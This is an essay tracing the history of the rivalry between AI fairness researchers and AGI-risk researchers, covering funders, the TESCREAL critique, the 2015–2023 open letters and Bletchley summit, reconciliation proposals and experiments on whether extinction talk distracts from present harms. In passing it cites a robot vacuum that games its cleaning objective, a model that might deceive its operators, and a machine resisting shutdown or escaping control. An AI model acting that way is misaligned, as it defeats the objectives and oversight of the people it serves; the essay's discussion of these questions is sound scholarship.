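Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, explained the split by where each faction starts its reasoning. His "futurists" start with a kind of impact, a lasting change in the fate of humanity, and look for technologies that could cause it. They consider AI alongside nuclear war and global warming, and give little thought to biased software. His "presentists" start with existing AI and ask how it affects people. Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, based this account on his reading and on conversations with both factions.

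The explanation accounts for some otherwise odd facts, such as why so many AGI-risk researchers are philosophers and cosmologists. People who already think human survival matters most don't need a background in computing to take an interest in a machine that might end it. Baum also noticed that the two factions can start from the same moral principle. A person who values all lives equally will object to a score that leads to Black defendants being jailed more often, but someone who extends that principle to everyone who might ever live may conclude that the score is a minor matter.

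Baum's account fits Bostrom very well, but Turing, Good and Yudkowsky started with machine intelligence, which Yudkowsky wanted to build. Baum allows for this by also tracing the futurists to the old ambition to create a general intelligence. His account fits his presentists less well. He traces them to the "AI winter", when the early predictions had failed and most researchers turned to narrow, practical programs. Most of those researchers had no particular interest in discrimination, whereas many FAccT researchers were interested in it before they looked at AI. Lawyers had been arguing about disparate impact since *Griggs*, and Barocas and Selbst applied the doctrine to data mining much as Bostrom applied his concern about extinction to machine intelligence.

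Each group may instead have come to AI already worried about a particular harm. If so, the case for separate origins is stronger than Baum made it, because neither group needed the other to find its subject.

### Who paid for the early work

The Singularity Institute depended on donations from people who had made money in technology. Thiel eventually gave it more than $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and became a donor. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he helped start the Future of Life Institute, which in 2015 began distributing $10 million from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. Thiel and Tallinn also funded the technology they were worried about, as early investors in DeepMind, whose founders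 had sought Thiel out around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit.

Effective altruists became concerned about AI risk later and needed persuading. The movement grew out of groups such as GiveWell, which started in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes its early members as a small community mostly interested in malaria nets, deworming and donating kidneys. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained at length why he would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. He doubted that the organisation was up to its task and thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a tool that works out the best answer and shows it to a person without acting on it, as a map program suggests a route.

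Within four years Karnofsky had changed his mind. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made AI risk a priority and gave about $5.5 million to set up Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), effective altruists dominate AI safety partly because they took it up so early. They were early compared with other large donors, but the Singularity Institute was already twelve years old when Karnofsky turned it down, so effective altruism adopted an existing concern.

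The largest burst of money came from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched in February 2022. It committed more than $100 million to various causes within months, then closed in November when his exchange collapsed. Some of the money went to computer science professors so they could take a term off teaching to research AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the recipients, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that they treated the money as one more grant and did not ask what project was behind it.

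Fairness research developed in more ordinary places: a testing organisation, universities and a side event at a machine-learning conference. Microsoft employed Dwork and Crawford and helped fund the start of Data & Society, a New York institute that has studied the social effects of data since 2014. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur later became important funders.

So the early fairness researchers relied on technology companies, while the early AGI-risk researchers relied on people whom such companies had made rich. A few donors eventually supported both groups. Reid Hoffman, for example, backed OpenAI when it began in 2015 and gave money to the ethics fund at MIT and Harvard two years later. By then each group had been at work for years. Shared funding that starts so late fits the separate-origins account. For the offshoot account to hold, one group would have to owe its existence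 to shared funding, and there is no record of that.

### How the AGI-risk researchers became a field

In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in *First Monday* in 2024, Ahmed and four colleagues described how donors and scattered enthusiasts became a field. An epistemic culture is the set of habits a group of experts uses to decide what it knows, including whom its members trust and where they publish. Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team began in 2022 by looking at what the FTX Future Fund was paying for.

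They found that the field was built on three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. Each idea had its own followers at first, but these groups overlapped so much that they merged. The team then studied four activities that hold the resulting community together.

- *Forums and career advice.* A computer science student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, ask a careers charity what to do about it, and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forums in the evening.
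- *Forecasting.* Members estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end badly, and the estimates tell newcomers how urgent the work is.
- *Research papers.* Much of the research goes straight onto forums without peer review, so others can build on it within days.
- *Prizes.* In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its own estimates about AI. The fund collapsed before it could award anything.

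Recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. Besides *Superintelligence*, they read Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, both by Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism. A student could go through all this without reading a book about discrimination. When Ahmed was a graduate student at Berkeley, she often met these people around academic events, and some told her they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

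The study is weak as history because it starts with an effective altruist's grants, so it finds many effective altruists and misses anyone who worked on AGI without such money. It also describes the community as it was in 2022 and deliberately leaves out AI ethics, so it cannot compare the two communities. Ahmed says in the Overthink interview that people worked on bias for many years before a community called itself "AI safety". This is true of the name, but concern about AGI risk is older than the name. The study is still good evidence that AGI-risk researchers trained and hired their own successors and had their own reading list.

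### Gebru and Torres's argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres agree that concern about AGI has its own origins, and they think those origins are shameful. Torres, a philosopher, spent about ten years among longtermists, working largely on AI safety, before turning against the movement. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" came out in 2024 in the same journal as Ahmed's. On its page about the paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the rise of AGI as a dominant goal to a set of values that go back to Anglo-American eugenics.

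TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion and centre their hopes or fears on it. Modern cosmists want to spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Torres says the acronym began as a way to save space, because Bostrom alone had links to nearly every item on the list and spelling them out for each person made the paper unmanageable.

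The argument has five steps:

1. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some of them imagined going further and producing a species superior to humans. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" for such hopes in 1957, and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
2. In the 1970s genetic engineering suggested a quicker method, which would change individuals directly instead of waiting for generations of breeding. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanism, which dates from the late 1980s, belongs to it.
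3. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its members and its picture of the future.
4. People from these circles revived the goal of AGI. Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Gebru was struck by how openly he wanted it to lead beyond humanity. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis moved in the same circles before they co-founded DeepMind.
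5. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic project of making a superior being, and eugenic attitudes about which people matter have come along with it.

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google bought DeepMind to make money, but DeepMind's founders had started it because they thought superintelligence would be the most important event in history. Torres added that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

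The fourth step is the strongest. Baum tells a similar story from a friendlier position: most researchers had given up on human-level AI, and some avoided the subject for fear of losing respectability. It took people with unusual beliefs to keep working on it. But Torres's claim about what would have happened without them goes too far. Turing, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky all expected machines to match human thought, decades before the Extropians' email list. The aim is as old as the field, and somebody would probably have returned to it once computers became fast enough.

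The second step depends on what was wrong with eugenics. Torres considers it uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of eugenics, but transhumanists point out that they want people to choose for themselves. Coercion was a large part of the evil, since California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people. Torres doubts that a voluntary programme would stay voluntary. But eugenicists also ranked people by worth, which free choice does not prevent. Torres found leading longtermists approvingly citing Charles Murray, who is best known for linking race, intelligence and genes. Bostrom claimed in a 1996 email to the Extropian list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email in 2023. These writings are stronger evidence for the charge than a line of descent from Huxley could be.

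### Do the members of the bundle agree?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of people AI could have saved. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres tends to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all.

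Brennan concedes, though, that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only have their argument because they agree that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that the descendants of humanity should settle the stars. Republicans and Democrats would look like members of one party to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and free speech. Outsiders may likewise need a word for what Silicon Valley takes for granted.

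Gebru and Torres can accept most of this. According to a summary of their paper by the educational group Globaia, they claim only that the seven ideologies drive the race, not that everyone associated with them holds all the views. Torres also recognises a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers", and thinks they share a vision of utopia but disagree about the odds of dying before reaching it.

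Torres expects the doomers to join the race once they believe someone has solved alignment. Häggström used to think it absurd to group safety researchers with accelerationists, but he now sees some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and went on racing. Until about 2022, many safety researchers also avoided calling for a slowdown, for fear of looking like Luddites. Häggström still regards the two camps as natural enemies, and he is right about their current policies. If one person wants a worldwide halt and another wants no restrictions, a word that covers both is of little use for predicting how either will vote, even if both want to colonize space.

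### Newcomers from AI research

Some of the best-known people who warn about AGI became concerned through their own work on AI. In his textbook, first published in 1995, Stuart Russell asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Most AI researchers at the time treated that question as a subject for fiction. Russell returned to it in earnest in the 2010s.

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop neural networks, used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind in early 2023 while trying to design computers that would work more like brains and use less power. He came to think that digital models were better designed for learning than the brain. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections, while people can only explain things to each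 other in sentences. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries until he saw what ChatGPT could do. He has said that he then began to worry about whether his young grandson would have a life in twenty years. Bengio comes closest to fitting the offshoot account, because he came to AGI risk from AI ethics. In 2017 he had helped launch the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles on privacy, fairness and other present-day concerns. But he turned to AGI risk in 2023, when that field was already more than twenty years old.

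None of the three needed Huxley or the Extropians to become worried, which counts against the claim that the worry only makes sense inside the bundle. But they were not wholly independent of it. By its third edition, Russell's textbook discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and Bengio had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before ChatGPT made him take its concerns seriously. Their careers show that an expert can reach the concern through the technology, but not how the concern began, because people on Gebru and Torres's list had already supplied much of the vocabulary and most of the institutes.

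Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting short a quotation from Hinton. Hinton said that he considered superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and added that the latter "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison but cut the last fourteen words, which include that addition. If he is right, readers of the paper would think Hinton does not care about discrimination.

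### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Even a complete history of the ideas behind concern about AGI would not show whether AGI is dangerous. Whether a machine will resist being switched off, for example, does not depend on whether the first person to predict this had read Julian Huxley.

The argument from ancestry would also apply to fairness research. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and his disciple Karl Pearson developed it while running a eugenics laboratory. Darlington used correlations to prove that definitions of fairness conflict. Carl Brigham, who created the SAT, had published a book on the supposed superiority of the "Nordic race", though he later retracted its conclusions. Cleary's definition of bias began as a way to check the SAT, and nobody should think less of her work because of this history.

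Gebru and Torres could answer that Cleary used the eugenicists' tools to look for unfairness, whereas transhumanists kept the aim of creating a superior being. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on people's aims rather than the ancestry of their ideas, so one has to judge directly what people want today.

A field's origins can still be a reason for caution. When most of the people who estimate a danger joined the field because they already feared it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of AI safety, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". That suspicion is a good reason to check the arguments themselves.

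One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on the charge of a eugenic past. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it is for and what counts as failure. Nobody can write such a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres conclude that a promise of "safe AGI" cannot be checked and that companies should build systems with specific uses instead. Yudkowsky, who wants AGI research to stop for his own reasons, would find little to object to in that conclusion.

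## How the two groups came to define themselves against each other, 2014 to 2023

Until 2014 the two groups had little to argue about, because hardly anyone outside a few institutes and email lists had heard the case for worrying about AGI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought that case to a mass audience within months of its publication. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Some AI researchers resented the coverage, which they thought gave a one-sided picture of their field.

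Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, looked for something the worried and the annoyed could both support. About eighty people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, without reporters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the meeting and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. The sessions covered jobs, the law, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Musk and Bostrom spoke about an intelligence explosion, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel.

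The meeting brought together AGI-risk researchers, computer scientists, economists and lawyers, but almost no one who studied unfair software. The first FAT/ML workshop had met in Montreal three weeks earlier, yet neither of its organisers, Barocas and Hardt, appears in the caption to the San Juan group photograph. The closest link was through older fields. The photograph includes James Moor, who gave computer ethics its usual definition, and Wendell Wallach, co-author of *Moral Machines*.

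The meeting's open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, and mostly says research on avoiding AI's pitfalls is worthwhile. It had more than 70 signatories on 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and eventually more than 8,000. Yudkowsky signed, but so did Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who both thought the fear of superintelligence was overblown.

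An accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divides the work into "short-term" and "long-term" priorities. The short-term list covers jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and reliable software. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. *Research Priorities* argues that some long-term research is justified even if the chance of human-level AI is not high, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

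Race and gender come up once in the short-term list, in a sentence about who might lose income to automation. Nothing on the list concerns software that discriminates, so a fairness researcher reading it would have found that someone else had defined the short-term problems and left out her subject.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Its founders included Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher, who had both been in San Juan. Another founder, Sam Altman, had written that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Like DeepMind, OpenAI had founders who feared AGI and meant to build it, which made it harder for critics to believe the fear was sincere.

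### Dismissals from two directions

Some of the first dismissals of long-term AI risk came from people who built AI. In early 2015, Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. It took researchers only years to find better algorithms, which helped programs close most of that gap.

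Ng repeated the line about Mars in March 2016, the day after a Google program won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. He was more worried about unemployment, and suggested that governments might pay displaced workers to study. Stuart Russell later compared the AI industry instead to a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

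Kate Crawford, by contrast, thought the builders were too complacent about what they had already built. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016, she complained that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". Perhaps the biggest threat to them was an AI "apex predator", she wrote, but people who already faced bias were under threat now.

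Evidence could in principle settle the claim about distraction. Crawford's remark about affluent white men was more personal, because it attributed a belief to the comfort of the people who held it. An AGI-risk researcher could reply that being rich does not make anyone wrong. But her remark can also be read as a complaint about which warnings get heard, and who is speaking matters to that complaint even if the speakers are right.

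Crawford spoke for the FAccT side more than Ng did. Her list of publications for that year includes a paper with Barocas and others for the FAT/ML workshop. In October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo repeated the charge of distraction in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). Calo had given the opening talk on law in San Juan, so the complaint came partly from someone who had attended that meeting.

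Etzioni's attack on Bostrom that autumn resembled Ng's. He asked fellows of AAAI, the main American AI society, when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had given the majority's answer in Etzioni's survey but was still worried. Etzioni had not asked about danger, but Bostrom had asked leading researchers about it, and according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would also mean ignoring climate change.

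This was a convincing answer to the survey, though readers might have liked to know that Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and the exchange ended politely. Dafoe and Russell also listed Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as people who had pointed out the danger. They did not mention fairness research, and had no reason to, since Etzioni had not mentioned it.

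### Shared ventures, 2016 to 2018

While these arguments went on, several organisations tried to include both groups. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its first two chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had helped organise the San Juan meeting. The early board included Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. Bostrom's institute and Data & Society in New York joined in 2017.

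The Partnership ran separate programmes on safety-critical AI and on fairness, transparency and accountability. Its most useful product was probably the AI Incident Database, announced in 2020, which collects cases in which AI systems caused real harm, such as a car hitting someone or a program treating people unfairly. But the companies remained in charge. The digital-rights group Access Now left in October 2020, saying that civil society had a shrinking role and had not changed the companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on technologies such as face recognition, which some members sold.

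The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that all three of the Centre's founders gave talks or sat on panels, and that colleagues from Bostrom's institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre also attended. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Several concern superintelligence or existential risk. Under one, any machine involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check, which COMPAS did not do. None of the 23 mentions discrimination, although ProPublica had published its investigation eight months earlier.

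The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) probably did the most to bring the two groups together. It first met in New Orleans in February 2018, and an AGI-risk researcher, Huw Price of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped to start it and was one of its chairs. This doesn't support the view that AGI-risk research was an offshoot of AI ethics, because by 2018 AGI-risk research had had its own institutions for years.

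AIES accepted papers on both bias and superintelligence, but attendees could skip either kind of session. Researchers interested mainly in fairness had their own conference three weeks later. The shared ventures let people from the two groups meet, but each group could still keep its own reading list, funders and standards of evidence.

### The contest over words

In the same years the groups also began to compete over names. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, an AGI-risk researcher, writes that he thinks people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their subject respectable, by letting the term cover ordinary problems such as keeping driverless cars from crashing. By his account, this worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers. Some of those worried about extinction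 then promoted "existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning.

Others used "alignment" for the specific problem of stopping a superintelligence from pursuing the wrong goals. People then began using the word for ordinary work on chatbots too. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

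This is one participant's view, and Krueger had a stake in the matter. He and Andrew Critch wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which helped popularise the term "existential safety". The documents from San Juan partly support him. In January 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called Bostrom and Yudkowsky "AI safety researchers", and the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* list AI safety among Bostrom's subjects. So the name "AI safety" was in use when Krueger says it was, but it is harder to show from documents whether anyone chose it to look respectable.

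"Short-term safety" caused more offence. Krueger recalls that the term lumped fairness research together with work on car crashes, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Like Häggström, he thought "long-term" misleading. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay meant to calm the dispute, adds the other group's objection that "short-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" lets the others congratulate themselves on their foresight.

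The same essay also criticizes every other label. "Ethics" is a strange name for one side when several of the best-known moral philosophers writing about AI are longtermists. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a man arrested because of a faulty face match has not suffered a safety failure. The labels matter because a government that sets up an "AI safety" body has to decide what it will study, and the name influences that decision.

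The dislike was mutual by August 2022, when Vox asked whether the two camps got along and answered "Hahaha, no." Ethics researchers complained that the AGI camp ignored harms already happening. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, partly agreed, writing that some people who worked on AGI policy tended to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. Many alignment researchers thought corporate ethics work was mostly public relations. Meredith Whittaker, who was on the ethics side and had left Google by then, had made much the same complaint when she joked that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from PR, legal and the Department of Defense to tell it.

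### The letters and the summit of 2023

On 22 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little.

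The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could endanger society. Emily Bender objected that the paper was not about AI becoming too powerful. In a joint reply on 31 March, she, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling machine-made text and pictures, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals. They attributed the harms to companies' actions, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power, so they wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems and hold them responsible for the results.

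The two texts had more in common than their tone suggests, since both called for governments to restrain the same companies, though for different reasons. Someone who fears that a machine will escape control will want laboratories to stop making more powerful ones, but such a pause changes very little for someone who fears the people in charge of the machine, because GPT-4 stays on sale.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, issued the next statement, declaring in 22 words that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies, among them Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Many FAccT researchers were suspicious because the company heads had signed.

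*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded the same day, arguing that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control it than the technology itself. In June an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July, was more cautious. It called extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but "not an impossibility", and argued for discussing real challenges instead. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote it, had been in San Juan and had signed the 2015 letter, whose supporters had stayed united as long as nobody asked them how likely the catastrophe was.

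In October, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023) made the opposing case in *Nature*. Matthew Connelly, a historian, was by then directing the Cambridge centre that Price had co-founded. The Future of Life Institute was more conciliatory. The same month, it joined Encode Justice, a youth group that had started by campaigning against biased algorithms, in a letter recommending three US policies to address both present and future harms.

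The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some critics did attend, including the AI Now Institute. On the first day, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, said in a speech in London that when a faulty algorithm causes an old man to lose his health insurance, the threat is existential for him.

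The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. It mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but its strongest warning is that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute. AGI-risk researchers therefore had more influence on the agenda, though the resulting reports have covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control.

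### Proposals for reconciliation

People had been trying to end the quarrel since its first year. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) answered Crawford by listing three things that would help with both kinds of danger: a profession that values AI's benefits to society above cleverness for its own sake, technical research on side effects, and competent government policy. To illustrate the technical research, he paired a military drone that must not kill civilians with a stock-trading superintelligence that must not attack people, since both would do damage while pursuing some other goal.

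In his 2018 paper, Baum proposed replacing the two factions, presentists and futurists, with "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, now or later, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its intellectual interest. He hoped that presentists and futurists would discover that they were all societalists. But nearly everyone claims to be one. Altman says he is building AGI to benefit humanity, so Baum's division would group him with Gebru.

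In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge accept the two groups as separate but suggest that they help each other. They argue that people worried about the distant future should take an interest in current policies and collaborations, because these could affect later outcomes, and that researchers on current problems could benefit from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. The exchange looks uneven, because a forecast of AGI is of little use to someone who thinks the forecasters are guessing, while a rule that lets outsiders inspect a risk score is useful to anyone who may one day want to inspect something more dangerous.

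In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on policy without fully agreeing on why. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law, where judges can agree on a ruling for different reasons. Suppose a bill would require companies to let independent inspectors test a model before release. One supporter wants to know whether the model marks down women's job applications, and another whether it would deceive its operators. Both can vote for the bill without discussing philosophy, but they could disagree over which test to run if the bill passes and the inspectors have time for only one.

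In 2023 a more political argument spread, that concentrated power causes both kinds of harm. On this view, a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and answer to almost nobody. Whether their systems are crude and biased or close to superintelligent, the same people are taking risks with other people's lives, so both groups should join a broad coalition to slow these companies down and regulate them. Lazar and colleagues had also argued that the danger came from the people who control the technology, but they wrote to oppose the extinction statement rather than to recruit its signatories.

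Unlike the earlier proposals, this one gives the groups a common opponent. It is also harder for AGI-risk researchers to accept, since many of them worked for the companies in question. The remedies may conflict too. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to use takes power away from its maker, but someone who thinks the model could help a terrorist or escape control would consider this about the worst thing a company could do. Concentrated power also cannot be the whole cause of the danger that worries AGI-risk researchers, because even a well-intentioned democratic government could lose control of a machine.

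None of the proposals is meant to settle how likely AI is to escape control, which *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* describes as the main difference between the groups. The essay lists some modest efforts to get people talking, such as a Stanford workshop and informal sessions alongside the 2023 FAccT conference. Feelings were strong enough that it withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people it thanked for their comments.

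Some FAccT researchers did not want a reconciliation. In a July 2023 essay, Bender objected even to calling the quarrel a schism, because the word implies that a single community had split, and she said there had never been one. She had a motive to say so, since she regarded only her own side as a proper field of scholarship. But the guest list in San Juan and the item missing from the 2015 priorities suggest that she was right about the history.

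## Does attention to extinction risk draw attention away from present harms?

Since Kate Crawford made the charge of distraction in 2016, critics have repeated it much more often than anyone has tested it. They also mean different things by it. Noema argued that people and institutions have limited attention. *AI and the falling sky* argues that the focus on extinction by AI overshadows other threats to humanity as well as unfairness. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that the public may accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

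Talk of extinction could use up public concern, money, talent or space on the legislative agenda. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

- *Public concern.* People who hear about extinction would have to worry less about, say, biased hiring software than similar people who don't. An experiment can test this.
- *Money.* A donor or government would have to refuse or cut funding for work on present harms in order to pay for work on extinction. Growth in both budgets counts against the claim but does not refute it, because the first might otherwise have grown faster.
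- *Talent.* People would have to choose AGI risk over a career in fairness research. If they would otherwise have been proving theorems or building chatbots, fairness research has lost nobody.
- *Legislation.* Legislators would have to drop or weaken a measure on present harms because they were busy with catastrophe. A law that deals properly with both is evidence against this.

### What five headlines did to public concern

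In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but they recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys for money, so these were not random samples of either country.

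One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The February experiment measured only capability, the May one only likelihood and impact, and the June one all three.

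The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
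| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and mostly did not make them less worried about anything else. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened (−0.42). The corrected P-value was 0.051, but narrowly missing the usual cut-off of 0.05 is a poor reason to ignore the result. The larger June experiment gives a better reason to discount it. Its figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as big as the one in May is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the people in the May experiment were British, and nobody has repeated it in Britain alone.

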